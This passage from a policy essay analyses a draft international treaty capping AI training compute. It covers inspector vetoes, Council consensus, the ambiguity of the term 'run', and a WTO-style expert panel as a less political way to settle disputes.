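| Whether an emergency change to the cap lasts beyond 30 days | The Executive Council | The old cap returns |
| Whether a confirmed violation leads to a joint response | The Executive Council | No joint response |

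Before training, a disagreement between inspectors protects the limit by keeping the run from starting. If an American inspector thinks a Chinese laboratory's application is the second stage of an earlier run, the inspector can refuse to sign, and the United States doesn't have to convince China or prove anyone's purpose. Once training has begun, the veto mostly protects the developer, because its government can block the pause and any joint sanction. The objection that powerful states will escape is therefore strongest against judgments made after training starts.

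The draft doesn't preserve an automatic rule, however. Article IV lets either inspector withhold approval or demand changes, and doesn't list the permitted grounds. An inspector could refuse a harmless run because the other side had refused one the week before. Inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the article doesn't limit them to that check. Drafters could require written reasons, set a deadline, and limit refusals to stated grounds, such as a link to earlier training that would put the total above the cap. These changes would make the power less arbitrary, but each government would have to trust someone to review the reasons.

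Other countries have less protection. A French or Indian laboratory would need signatures from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but neither France nor India would have a veto over American or Chinese runs. The two powers could tolerate each other's structuring while refusing everyone else's. The Council can invite other parties to its discussions, but they can't take part in its decisions unless it admits them as members, and each new member would add another veto over sanctions.

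The Director-General is only partly independent. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. Renewal requires consensus, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason not to offend either government.

Each government may also end up judging for itself whether another has exceeded the limits. The draft allows parties to act separately against an attempt to build superintelligence, and it presumes such an attempt when unauthorised development exceeds the limits. Suppose the United States decides that five declared Chinese runs are really one run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It could argue that the presumption applies and that it may act alone. China would reply that it had declared five lawful runs. Whether one nuclear power thinks it is entitled to disrupt another's data centres could then depend on the meaning of "run", which the draft does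 not define. That risk is a stronger reason to define the word carefully than any laboratory's need for certainty.

A less political arrangement would separate the finding from the response. A standing panel of technical experts could decide whether runs shared weights, data or direction, and its finding would take effect unless every Council member voted to reject it. The World Trade Organization adopted this rule for trade disputes in 1995. Under the earlier system, a losing government could block a ruling against it, but under the new one, a ruling took effect unless all members agreed to reject it.

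That system worked for more than two decades, but the United States then blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its ability to hear cases in December 2019. After that, a losing government could leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case. A compute treaty could make its panel harder to disable by keeping members in office until their successors arrived and keeping training paused during an appeal. It couldn't stop a major power from ignoring the panel or leaving the treaty, but a state could also ignore or leave a treaty with an automatic cap.
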